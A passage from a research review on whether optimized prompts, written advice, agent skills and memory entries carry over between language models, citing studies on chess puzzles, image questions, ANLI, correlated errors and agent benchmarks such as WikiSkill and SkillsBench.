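Lesort and colleagues then took the best prompt from each of seven models and gave it to the other seven. The eighth model, GPT-5.6 Luna, only received prompts, because its best prompt was the one it had started with. Of the 49 pairs, 31 improved, 16 got worse and two stayed the same, measured over three runs with the new prompt and three without. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven among the 47 changed pairs would occur about 4% of the time. But the pairs are not independent, since they involve only seven prompts, and one of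 those prompts accounts for seven of the gains. Without that prompt, the split is 24 to 16, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance about 27% of the time.

The exceptional prompt came from Jev 1.13, a model that solves only 7.27% of the puzzles by itself. Its prompt helped all seven other models, by between 0.18 points (a single puzzle) and 3.10 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained the most, rising from 14.49% to 17.59%. Prompts tuned on DeepSeek itself raised its score less, to 16.28% on average with the best optimizer. The comparison slightly favors Jev's prompt, because Lesort and colleagues chose each model's best prompt by its score on the test puzzles. That does not explain the whole difference, since the published spread implies that DeepSeek's best run with its own prompts reached about 16.6% at most.

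Jev supplied the errors, but Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is far better at chess than either model, wrote the prompt, so the result does not show that a weak chess player taught a stronger one. It may also matter that Jev, unlike the other models, picks a move from the list instead of writing text. It cannot make an illegal move or botch the format, so feedback on its errors can only be about chess. Feedback on the other models could also concern formatting, which helps only a model that makes formatting mistakes. With the starting prompt, the share of illegal or unreadable moves ranged from zero for Jev to 9% for Muse Spark. Lesort and colleagues did not test whether Jev's way of choosing moves affected the result.

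The prompt from Flash Lite, the model that gained most from tuning, made five of the seven other models worse. However, all four optimizers that clearly helped Flash Lite can add solved puzzles to the prompt as examples, and the prompts from the most successful one, SIMBA, were about 78% examples. Jev's best-scoring prompt came from GEPA, whose prompts are mostly written instructions. The contrast between Flash Lite's prompt and Jev's may therefore reflect the difference between examples and instructions rather than between the source models.

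Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) optimized prompts for models that answer questions about images (*Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?*). Most optimizers show the author model the question, the wrong answer and the right one, but not the image. Liu and colleagues had the author model, Qwen3.5-9B, describe the image from each failed question before seeing either answer. It then looked for recurring oversights and turned them into a checklist. For charts, the resulting prompt requires the model to "Read axis labels, units, and the legend mapping" before it reasons about sizes.

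They tuned prompts on three models and gave them unchanged to a fourth, Qwen3.5-4B. The scores are averages over eight sets of questions, including medical scans, charts and street scenes:

| Prompt given to Qwen3.5-4B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Tuned on Qwen3.5-4B by TextGrad, without images | 70.3% |
| Tuned on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with images | 71.5% |
| Tuned on Qwen3.5-4B by DSPy, without images | 72.0% |
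| Tuned on LLaVA-1.6-7B, with images | 72.1% |
| Tuned on Phi-3.5-vision, with images | 73.1% |
| Tuned on Qwen3.5-4B, with images | 75.0% |

Liu and colleagues emphasize that every transferred prompt beat TextGrad, a rival optimizer, even though TextGrad had worked on the target itself. TextGrad is a weak baseline here, since one of its prompts told the model to ignore any text when the questions required reading text in photographs. Against DSPy, another optimizer, one transferred prompt scored lower, one scored the same and one scored higher. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of transfer, because the transferred prompts both came from a different model and were written with access to the images. When Liu and colleagues tuned on Qwen3.5-4B with the same amount of feedback but no access to images, the score was 71.9%, about the same as for two of the three transferred prompts.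 Most of the benefit of seeing the images was therefore lost when those two prompts changed models. The study doesn't include a score for Qwen3.5-4B with an unoptimized prompt, so we don't know how much the transferred prompts improved its performance.

The best of the three transferred prompts came from the weakest source model. Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA and Phi averaged 60.1%, 58.7% and 55.9% with their own image-based prompts, but Phi's prompt helped Qwen3.5-4B the most and Qwen2.5-VL's helped it the least. Three sources are too few to establish a trend, but earlier work is consistent with this result. According to Lesort and colleagues, a 2022 study found that prompts transferred well from small models to large ones but not from large to small, and the GEPA paper reported that prompts from a small model can beat optimizers that run directly on a larger one. A weaker source model may make more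 basic mistakes for the prompt's author to write about.

### Losses on a judgment task

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, found that moving an optimized prompt to another model lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 points compared with the target model's ordinary instructions. The task was to decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They used 400 questions from ANLI R3, a set difficult enough to leave room for better prompts to help. They ran GEPA separately on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, then tested each model's prompt on every other model, for a total of 110 pairs. Moving a prompt from one model to another also had a different effect from moving one in the opposite direction.

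The borrowed prompts left an average of 90.4% of a model's answers unchanged, so about 38 of 400 changed, for a net loss of five or six correct answers. On average, at most 16 wrong answers became right and at most 22 right answers became wrong per pair. A 1.4-point loss in a single pair would be well within the range of chance. The average over 110 pairs is more reliable, although all the pairs share the same 400 questions and eleven prompts.

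In a related experiment, Chlenski and colleagues gave all eleven models the same ten prompts from one GEPA run and recorded how each prompt shifted the models' confidence on each question. On average, the shifts in one model accounted for only 9% of the variation in another's. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the figure was about 10%, even though their confidence under these prompts agreed closely (84% by the same measure). Two models that give similar answers may therefore respond quite differently to the same new instruction, which would help explain why transfer is hard to predict.

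### What could explain the disagreement

The four experiments differ in almost every respect, including what they compare the transferred prompt with:

| Experiment | Combinations tested | Unoptimized prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 16 | "Let's think step by step" | No consistent pattern |
| Lesort and colleagues | 49 | One-sentence instruction | 31 up, 16 down, 2 unchanged |
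| Liu and colleagues | 3 | None tested | 1.9 to 3.5 points below the target's own prompt |
| Chlenski and colleagues | 110 | Task description with the three labels | 1.4 points lower on average |

Advice about a procedure, such as reading a chart's axes first, may be useful to any model. On a judgment task like ANLI, the effect of advice depends more on how readily each model concludes that one statement follows from another. For example, a warning against jumping to conclusions would help a model that does so too readily and hurt one that is already too cautious. This would explain why transfer worked better in chess than on ANLI, but the studies also used different models, optimizers and starting prompts.

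Liu and colleagues used the same models and method for every kind of question, so their results allow a fairer comparison. On charts, two of the three transferred prompts scored higher than the target model's own prompt. All three scored lower than it on the other tasks, by 4 to 6 points on a set of radiology questions and by 4 to 7 on everyday scenes. These results only partly fit the idea, because the prompt for everyday scenes was also a checklist, which included looking for small or hidden objects, but it did not transfer as well as the one for charts. The scores for the target model's own prompt on everyday scenes also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points.

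**Room for improvement.** A model that makes few errors can't gain much from any lesson, but a model that makes many doesn't necessarily gain either. GPT-4o Mini solved only 6% of the chess puzzles, and neither its own tuned prompt nor any other model's clearly helped it. The chess study also reports how much each model gained from its own prompt, which makes it possible to separate room for improvement from responsiveness to prompts. Qwen3.8 27B, DeepSeek and Jev benefited clearly from both their own prompts and borrowed ones. Flash Lite gained most from its own prompt and nothing significant from the others'. By the study's count, Claude Haiku 4.5 shows the opposite pattern, but it gave identical answers in every run, and Lesort and colleagues counted any improvement for it as significant.

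**A weak starting prompt** may explain some of the gains, since almost any sensible chess advice might beat a single sentence that contains none. The pattern across studies fits this explanation. Transfer looked best against the one-sentence chess instruction and less reliable against "Let's think step by step" and the ANLI task description. The chess study offers a partial check, because one of its optimizers, COPRO, has the same author model rewrite the instruction but shows it only scores, not errors. COPRO raised Jev, Qwen and DeepSeek by 0.3 to 0.7 points, while GEPA, which uses written feedback on errors, raised them by 1.8 to 2.0. So for those three models, rewriting the instruction was not enough by itself to produce the larger gains. But GEPA's prompts were also several times longer, and these gains came from prompts optimized for each model, not borrowed ones. No one tested the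 borrowed prompts against a generic page of chess advice on the target models.

**Prompt length.** Ye and colleagues limited their prompts to 50 or 200 tokens and suggest that this may be why they found less transfer than the developers of PromptAgent, another optimizer. A longer prompt has room for advice that another model needs even if the source model barely does. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) took prompts containing worked examples, shortened them separately for each of six models, and ran every shortened prompt ten times on each of the other five. At the most predictable sampling setting, the prompt shortened for Qwen 2.5 32B failed on all five. Cutting a prompt down to what one model needs can therefore remove what others depend on. This doesn't show that longer lessons transfer better, because none of these designs can separate the effect of length from that of content.

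Repeated runs with a fixed prompt, as in the chess study, show how much a model's score varies, but not how much the prompts vary when an optimizer starts over. Three COPRO runs on Flash Lite produced prompts whose scores had a standard deviation of 3.46 points, more than the largest gain from Jev's prompt. Lesort and colleagues transferred only the best prompt from each source, and Chlenski and colleagues ran GEPA once per model, so neither study shows whether Jev, or any other model, is a good source of lessons or just happened to yield one good prompt. To find out, researchers would have to transfer several independently tuned prompts from each source.

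## Whether lessons transfer because models fail alike

A developer who gives model B a lesson drawn from model A's errors usually hopes that B makes the same errors. Models fail on many of the same cases, but the advice that Faisal and colleagues moved between models fixed these shared failures less than half as often as failures that only the target model made. The results in this section measure correct answers and completed tasks, not conduct such as honesty.

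### The phi coefficient

Researchers often measure the overlap between two models' failures with the phi coefficient (φ). This is the ordinary correlation between two columns of ones and zeros that record whether each model got each case right. If *a* is A's accuracy, *b* is B's accuracy and *c* is the share of cases that both get right, then

φ = (*c* − *a*·*b*) / √(*a*(1 − *a*)·*b*(1 − *b*))

The numerator is the difference between how often both models are right and how often that would happen if their results were unrelated. The denominator keeps φ between −1 and 1.

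Suppose that each model is right on 60% of cases and that both are right on 48%. Unrelated models would both be right on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. The top line is therefore 0.12, the bottom line is 0.24, and φ is 0.5. In a hundred cases, the results look like this:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 48 | 12 |
| A wrong | 12 | 28 |

B fails 40 cases. The source model also fails 28 of them, and only B fails the other 12. If the two models failed independently, we would expect them to share only 16 of the 40.

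φ has the same value whichever model is the source, and this limits its use for predicting transfer. Suppose that A fails only 10 cases in a hundred, while B fails 40, including all of A's. φ is then 0.41, the highest value possible with those error rates. All of A's failures are shared, so a lesson about them deals with problems that B also gets wrong. But three-quarters of B's failures are problems that A already solves, so a lesson going the other way would mostly be unnecessary.

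### How much failures overlap

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine families on a mixture of four standard tests and on a harder test, MMLU-Pro. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, and calculated the correlation between their errors on the false claims. Both studies compared pairs within a model family with pairs from different families:

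| | φ, same family | φ, different families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, four standard tests | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |

The probes are simple classifiers that derive a verdict from a model's internal activity. For the models' written answers, the average φ was 0.25. A source model from the target's own family therefore overlaps with the target only slightly more than one from another family. It may not share more failures with the target, because the number of shared failures also depends on how often each model fails. With mass-mean probes, both models accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time within families and 8.9% across families. With logistic probes, the rates were 8.4% within families and 8.9% across families.

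φ shows whether two models fail on the same question, but not whether they make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard and 42% on the larger. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even after the researchers allowed for a shared developer and similar size. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

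*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) distinguishes joint failure from agreement on the wrong answer. In the example above, at least one model fails on 52 cases and both fail on 28, or 54% of the 52. If the models gave the same wrong answer on half of those 28 cases, they would share a wrong answer on 27% of the 52. Tieman and Markou took five answers per question from each of 38 models, so that one unlucky answer would not make a model count as failing. They also found a way to estimate overlap without an answer key. Pairs of models whose replies to everyday prompts were less similar in structure, as measured with a file-compression program, shared fewer wrong answers on unrelated tests. The link was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 after they controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning.

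Models whose errors overlap strongly may still be able to help one another. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. Chen found a larger share of questions that no model got right in mathematics. All 67 models in a larger pool failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model based on the overlap between pairs predicted 2.3%. A lesson about those 17 problems could not draw on a correct solution from any model in that pool.

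Many models also share some weaknesses to attack, though other weaknesses are specific to one model. Research cited by Faisal and colleagues finds that attacks transfer more readily between models with similar internal representations.

### Warning signs in agents' behavior

Agents may also behave alike when a task is going wrong. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) studied records of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet working on the same customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. They turned each run into a sequence of actions, such as looking up a reservation or replying to the customer, and mapped which actions followed which. A single map built from all four models' runs could reproduce each model's sequences.

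They then trained classifiers to predict failure, each on one model's runs. The features included how often the agent reached each point on the map, how often errors occurred there, and how unusual the order of actions was. Each classifier's score, called AUROC, is the chance that it ranks a random failed run as more likely to fail than a random successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. The classifiers averaged 0.877 on the model they were trained on and 0.786 on the others, across 36 pairings, so they kept about three-quarters of their advantage over guessing. Transfer was best for the telecom tasks, where the average fell from 0.956 to 0.905, and worse for the airline tasks, where it fell from 0.926 to 0.773. In the shop tasks, the worst pairing scored 0.54, barely better than guessing.

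Cho and colleagues attribute the drop to failure modes that are partly specific to each model. But the part that carried over need not reflect shared mistakes. Across their datasets, failed runs were longer than successful ones but included no more kinds of step, which suggests that the agents were repeating steps. An agent might do this whatever had confused it. A warning about repetition might therefore help several models notice that they are stuck, although it would not tell them what to do instead. The researchers did not write or test such lessons.

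### Advice moved between four small models

Faisal and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-4-E2B and Gemma-4-E4B on four programming tasks: writing a program, predicting whether a program would crash and with what error, finding an input that would produce a given output, and predicting the output for a given input. GPT-5.4-mini diagnosed the cases where extended reasoning had changed a model's result, and GPT-5.4 combined the diagnoses into short advice, which added about 56 tokens to the original prompt on average.

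With reasoning turned off, a model's own advice raised its accuracy in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task, and ten of those gains were statistically significant. The largest gain was 11.5 points, for Qwen3-4B on predicting crashes.

The researchers then gave each model's prompt to the other three, again with reasoning turned off. This made 12 directed pairs of source and target. For three of the tasks, they split the problems into five parts and tested every pair on each part, using prompts written without it. For program writing, they wrote the prompts from the two newest releases of a benchmark called LiveCodeBench and tested them on four older releases. In total there were 228 evaluations:

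| Task | Accuracy without advice | Own-lesson gain | Transfer gain | Evaluations up / down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting crashes | 58.6% | +6.0 | +4.4 | 48 / 9 |
| Writing programs | 53.5% | +3.6 | +2.7 | 34 / 9 |
| Finding an input | 66.6% | +3.5 | −0.7 | 32 / 25 |
| Predicting output | 80.1% | +0.8 | −0.7 | 34 / 25 |
| All evaluations | | +3.5 | +1.3 | 148 / 68 |

On crashes and program writing, lessons from another model produced about three-quarters of the gain that a model's own lessons did. On the other two tasks, slightly more than half of the evaluations improved, but the losses in the rest were larger, so the average change was negative.

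Faisal and colleagues suggest that any model can easily reuse checks with a definite answer, such as whether an operation works on a given type of data. They say reasoning did not consistently help the models on the input and output tasks, so GPT had no consistent advice to extract. This explanation fits the output task, where even a model's own advice raised scores by only 0.8 points. It fits the input task less well, because a model's own advice raised scores there by 3.5 points, about as much as on program writing, and the benefit disappeared only when the advice came from a different model.

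Each prompt contained instructions based on cases where reasoning had helped and warnings based on cases where it had hurt. In another experiment, the researchers rebuilt the prompts without the warnings. Models using their own advice then did 3.6 points better on the input task, but 1.4 points worse on crashes and 1.5 points worse on program writing. So the warnings for the input task hurt even the models they came from. They may have hurt other models more, but the researchers did not test transfer without them.

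The direction of transfer mattered too. Advice from Gemma-4-E4B raised the accuracy of the smaller Gemma-4-E2B by 4.2 points on average, while advice from E2B lowered E4B's accuracy by 2.4 points. φ averaged 0.45 for this pair, but it is the same in both directions, so it could not have predicted the difference.

### Which failures the advice fixed

To see whether shared failures explained the gains, Faisal and colleagues divided each target's failures according to whether the source had also failed. They then counted how many the target got right with the source's advice:

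| Task | Average φ | Shared failures fixed | Target-only failures fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 0.52 | 13.1% | 48.6% |
| Predicting crashes | 0.44 | 17.6% | 40.0% |
| Predicting output | 0.42 | 22.7% | 48.6% |
| Finding an input | 0.29 | 30.1% | 52.3% |
| All evaluations | 0.41 | 21.3% | 47.3% |

The advice fixed a larger share of target-only failures than of shared failures in every task. It also fixed fewer shared failures in tasks where φ was higher, but four tasks are too few to establish a trend.

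The study does not report how many right answers the transferred advice broke, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. On crashes, a typical target failed about 41 of every 100 problems. If source and target were equally accurate, a φ of 0.44 would make about 28 of those failures shared and 14 target-only. At the published rates, the advice fixed about five of each, or ten in total. The net gain was only 4.4, so about six right answers must have become wrong. The same calculation for the input task gives about 14 answers fixed and 14 broken. Some of these answers would probably have changed without any advice.

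φ itself barely predicted the transfer gain. Across the 228 evaluations, the rank correlation between the two was 0.10, where 1 would mean that pairs with more overlap always gained more. Within single tasks it ranged from −0.18 for crashes to 0.22 for program writing, and none of these figures was statistically significant.

This is weak evidence that overlap makes no difference. In the three tasks other than program writing, each evaluation used about 160 to 200 problems. If as many answers changed as estimated above, the gain in each evaluation would have a standard error of roughly 3 to 4 points. That much noise would make even a real relationship look weak. The four models also form only six distinct pairs, so there was little variety in φ.

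### Why target-only failures were easier to fix

The simplest explanation for why models fail on the same problems is that some problems are harder than others. A problem that two models both fail is probably hard, since if either had solved it, we would know that at least some small model can. The same issue arises in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program independently in the hope that the versions will fail on different inputs. Faisal and colleagues cite a 1985 theory showing that, if some inputs are harder than others, independent programs can fail together without sharing any faulty design.

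In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a classic experiment of this kind with 48 programs written by AI agents and a million random inputs. They traced many of the joint failures to especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, and advice to check data types does not clarify an ambiguous specification.

Difficulty probably doesn't fully explain shared failures, because models often choose the same wrong option, as they did on Colombian law. A shared misconception like this may be easy to correct once someone points it out. Overlap alone cannot show whether two failures have the same cause, so *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) includes a manual analysis of faults. Faisal and colleagues recorded only whether models were right or wrong, so the shared failures they found may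 include common misconceptions and unrelated mistakes on hard problems.

A second attempt could produce the same pattern by chance, even if the advice did nothing. The models answered each problem only once per prompt, at a temperature (0.7) that makes their answers vary. The paper acknowledges that this variation may account for some of the differences, but it reports no control in which the target model answers again with its original prompt.

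A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Each model has an 80% chance of solving each problem in the easy half of a test and a 20% chance on each problem in the hard half. Both models take the test once, and B then retries the problems it failed, without any advice. B would solve 50% of its target-only failures (the problems A solved) and 24% of the shared ones, close to the published 47% and 21%. The first rate is higher because a problem that A solved is more likely to be an easy one that B missed by bad luck.

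This example probably exaggerates the effect, because it assumes that two attempts by one model differ as much as attempts by two models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated unknown quantities. On the main set of questions, the errors in single answers correlated at 0.91 between two attempts by the same model and at 0.59 between different models.

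Rerunning a model without advice would fix a share of its failures equal to its accuracy times (1 − φ), where φ now measures the overlap between two runs of the same model. On crashes, where accuracy is 59%, a rerun would fix 12% of failures if φ is assumed to be 0.8. The transferred advice fixed about 25% by the estimate above, so luck could account for about half of its fixes. The actual φ between runs is unknown, but the researchers could measure it by running each model once more.

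The average gains of 3.5 and 1.3 points do not have this problem. Lucky and unlucky answers are as likely before the advice as after it, so they tend to cancel out across all the problems. They distort the comparison between shared and target-only failures because it includes only problems that the target got wrong the first time.

Faisal and colleagues combine two explanations, difficulty and **a remedy from the source**. The source already solves the problems that only the target fails, so its advice is more likely to contain what the target needs. Their method makes this less certain, because they gave GPT only cases where reasoning had changed the source's result. GPT therefore had no examples of how the source solved problems that it got right both with and without reasoning. The source's advice could still help the target with those problems, but only if it was general enough to apply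 to them.

Training experiments give the idea some support. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on the answers of smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger model improved more when the two models' mistakes were less similar (correlation −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy). The smaller model also got some test questions right that a larger model trained on the correct answers got wrong. A larger model trained on the smaller model's answers got 42.2% of these right. Some of that may be ordinary variation between training runs, but it suggests that a weaker model can supply knowledge that a stronger one lacks. These experiments used the smaller model's own answers as training data, whereas in the advice experiment GPT was given the correct answers before it wrote the lessons.

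Advice from a third model, C, could help separate these explanations. Researchers would sort B's failures by whether A had solved the same problems, then give B advice from C. If B still fixed more of the problems A had solved, A's advice could not be the reason, and difficulty or luck would be more likely. Faisal and colleagues tested every pairing of their four models, so they may already have the data for this comparison.

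### Whether to write rules from shared failures

These results are consistent with Ren and colleagues' advice to write rules from failures that several models share, because the two studies make different comparisons. Ren and colleagues start with the source's failures and write no rules for those that only the source makes, since such rules cannot help a target that already solves those problems. Faisal and colleagues start with the target's failures, so their comparison excludes problems that only the source gets wrong.

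Shared failures are harder to fix, but they can also produce many fixes because there are more of them. In the example with a φ of 0.5, B had 28 shared failures and 12 target-only failures. At the average rates that Faisal and colleagues found, transferred advice would fix about six of each. A developer who ignored the shared failures would miss about half of the fixes.

The practical disagreement is about problems that the source solves and another model does not. Ren and colleagues' method leaves these problems out, but if Faisal and colleagues' result reflects more than luck, advice is most likely to succeed on them. Leaving them out makes sense for a developer who wants to improve the source without harming other models, but not for one who wants to improve the target.

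Faisal and colleagues produced their advice without regard to which failures the models shared, while Ren and colleagues' method draws rules only from shared failures. Neither study compares the two approaches. A direct test would have the same author write one lesson from shared failures and another from an equal number of failures that only the source model made, then try both lessons on a model that wasn't used to select the failures.

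## Agent skills and memories reused unchanged by other models

Most of the lessons so far were short prompts for questions with a single answer. An agent that searches files, runs code or moves through a simulated house leaves a much longer record of each attempt, called a *trace*. Several systems turn traces into skills or memory entries, and a different model can load these skills and entries unchanged. The experiments here measure correct answers and completed tasks, not conduct.

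### How traces become a skill

Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2026), in *WikiSkill*, describe a system from Google Research that keeps the agent's traces, a knowledge base (the wiki) and the skills in separate folders. The agent starts without any skills and goes through up to eight rounds:

1. The agent attempts a set of training tasks with its current skills in the prompt.
2. A model acting as "wiki maintainer" reads up to five failed and three successful traces and works out what caused the results. It writes or updates a short wiki page on each recurring pattern, with the evidence and any known solution.
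3. A "skill proposer" reads the wiki, the history of earlier proposals and at least four traces. It then proposes one new skill or one edit to an existing skill.
4. The agent attempts a separate set of validation tasks with the change in place. If the score beats the best so far, the system keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the old skills, but the wiki keeps its pages and a record of the rejected proposal.

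In one run on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, Qwen-3.6-27B kept picking up an object, examining it and putting it back. The first proposed skill, "goal-directed-action", did not raise the validation score, so the system discarded it. In the next round the proposer, which could see that rejection, wrote a more concrete rule, "Never Return an Item to Its Origin Location", which passed. The agent later got stuck in other loops, and a further edit added a rule to perform each type of operation only once per item.

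The validation sets contain only 10 to 40 tasks, so one extra success is enough for a change to pass, and some skills probably passed by luck. To allow for this, Tang and colleagues ran the whole process three times per model and averaged the test scores. Each model developed its own skills, so the source model also appears to have written them.

### What happened when the skills changed models

Tang and colleagues put the full text of the skills developed by Qwen-3.5-4B, Qwen-3.6-27B and Gemini-3.5-Flash into other models' prompts. The target model scored higher with the transferred skill than with no skill in 49 of the 56 combinations of source model, target model and benchmark. In 54 of the combinations, the target also had its own skill. It scored higher with the transferred skill than with its own in 23 of these, lower in 28 and the same in three.

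The results depended heavily on the type of task. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, every transfer helped:

| Target (mathematics) | No skill | Own skill | From Qwen 4B | From Qwen 27B | From Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 29.1% | 49.7% | – | 59.7% | 62.6% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 28.2% | 56.3% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 53.0% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 33.9% | 61.9% | 62.6% | – | 65.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 33.9% | 56.7% | 73.1% | 73.7% | 61.8% |
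| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 33.0% | 72.6% | 67.5% | 73.9% | – |

The smallest model's skills raised Gemini's score from 33.0% to 67.5%, and in ten of the 12 transfers the transferred skills beat the target model's own. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that the skills contain general procedures. But some of the advice may be about how this test words its right and wrong options, which would help any model on the test without making it better at mathematics. In *SkillOpt*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried a skill from one set of olympiad problems on a different set, and it raised the scores of three GPT models by only 1.3 to 3.7 points.

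On spreadsheet tasks, the same small model's skills did great damage:

| Target (spreadsheets) | No skill | Own skill | From Qwen 4B | From Qwen 27B | From Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 14.6% | 21.1% | – | 33.0% | 23.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 24.3% | 33.6% | 25.0% | 50.5% | 48.8% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 40.8% | 81.7% | 40.6% | – | 76.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 48.3% | 68.0% | 37.1% | 72.0% | 68.8% |
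| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 50.5% | 76.6% | 18.1% | 63.4% | – |

These skills were worse for models that were better at spreadsheets. They raised the small model's own score by 6.5 points and the 9B model's by 0.7, but lowered the 27B model's by 0.2, Gemma's by 11.2 and Gemini's by 32.4. For its score to fall that far, Gemini must have failed at least 64% of the tasks it had solved without the skills.

Tang and colleagues found two causes. First, the skills contained workarounds that helped the small model avoid crashes, such as writing Python as single-line commands and following certain rules for converting text. These workarounds kept Gemini from writing one complete script for the whole job. Second, the skills split diagnosis into many small checks, which could use up Gemini's allowed steps before it finished.

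Lower activation precision in the stronger models explains only part of this, because Gemini scored lower with the small model's skills (18.1%) than the small model did with them (21.1%). A workaround replaces the target model's own method, so it does the most harm when that method was good. Such losses are one reason some researchers rewrite a skill before giving it to another model.

Results on the other three benchmarks fell between these extremes. All 12 transfers helped on web-search questions, by 5 to 24 points, but only one helped more than the target's own skills. All eight transfers helped on household chores, although Gemini gained only about a point because it already completed 86% of them. On questions about long documents, four of the 12 transfers lowered the score.

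### Finding a procedure and carrying it out

The document questions are about historical US Treasury bulletins, and answering them requires searching long files and financial tables. Qwen-3.5-4B developed a search procedure for this. When the models used the procedure, Qwen-3.5-4B's score fell from 30.2% to 28.5%, while Qwen-3.6-27B's rose from 42.1% to 52.9%, close to the 53.7% it reached with its own skills. Judging from the traces, small models seem to have lost track of the instructions while working through the long documents and gone back to their usual way of reading, while the larger model seems to have followed the steps.

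The small model answered about three fewer questions correctly out of 172, so its skills may have had no effect on it. The larger model answered about 19 more correctly. Tang and colleagues conclude that discovering a useful procedure and executing it are different abilities. A test in which a model uses only its own skills can't separate them, because a low score could mean that the skill is bad or that the model can't follow it.

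A model's general strength does not fully determine whether it can use a procedure, though. Gemini had the highest score on these questions without skills, and its own skills added 12.1 points, but neither Qwen model's skills helped it. Gemma gained at most 0.9 points from any document skills, including its own.

Giving many models the same skills shows more directly how much the targets differ. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 87 tasks in areas such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Human contributors drew the skills from their own expertise or from public collections, not from the failures of any model in the test. The paper tested 18 combinations of a model and a *harness*, the software that connects a model to its files and tools. With the skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7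 percentage points.

Fifteen of the models used the same harness, OpenHands, which makes them easier to compare. The nine that passed between 20% and 35% of the tasks without skills gained 19 points on average, while the four that passed more than 40% gained about 11, perhaps because strong models needed the advice less. The weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained the least, which would fit the idea that some models can't carry out good advice, but the second weakest, MiniMax M2.7, gained 16.8 points.

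The harness also affected the gains. The skills added 18.2 points for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code but only 11.1 in OpenHands. Researchers who change the harness along with the model could therefore mistake one effect for the other.

The average gain probably overstates what skills do in general, because reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Li and colleagues also did not test a control text of equal length. The skills lowered the average result on 13 of the 87 tasks. Some prescribed more steps than the task needed, some replaced a better approach the model would have taken on its own, and some relied on a tool the agent could not debug. The first two problems resemble those Gemini had with the small model's spreadsheet skills, but here the skills came from human experts.

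In three of the combinations, the researchers also had the model write its own skills before it attempted the task. Pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than without skills. The agents sometimes never found the skills they had written, spent so much effort writing them that too little was left for the task, or followed wrong advice that was stated confidently. These skills had not been tested repeatedly, as they are in WikiSkill, so the result doesn't contradict WikiSkill's gains from self-developed skills.

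In ordinary use, an agent also has to pick the right skill from those installed. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a design for a benchmark, points out that most of the evidence comes from hand-picked skills and agents with no memory of earlier work. In SkillsBench, agents usually opened the skills supplied for a task, and many of the remaining failures came after they had opened them.

### Memories from another model

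Memory entries are shorter than skills, and an agent normally sees only a few at a time. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, built such a system for programming agents. Before each task, it retrieves the three stored memories that best match the task and adds them to the prompt. The memories always come from other benchmarks, so they can't contain answers to the test. The researchers also swapped memories between models and measured the average success rate on three benchmarks:

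| Target | No memories | Another model's memories | Own memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 51.5% | 51.8% (DeepSeek V3.2), 52.8% (Qwen3-Coder) | 54.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48.6% | 50.1% (GPT-5-mini) | 51.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 40.2% | 41.3% (GPT-5-mini) | 41.3% |

In all four cases, the target model scored higher on average with another model's memories than with none. Its own memories helped more in three cases and equally in the fourth. The gains from another model's memories were only 0.3 to 1.5 points, and with at most 100 tasks per benchmark, any one of them could be due to chance. Across the 12 individual benchmark results, scores rose in six, did not change in two and fell in four. For example, GPT-5-mini did slightly worse at fixing real software with either of the other models' memories than with none.

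Kim and colleagues argue that memories transfer between models because they mostly contain general working habits, such as inspecting the code first, making small edits and testing the result. When they examined tasks that GPT-5-mini solved with memories from other kinds of programming but not without them, they attributed 5.5% of the gains to a specific algorithm or strategy.

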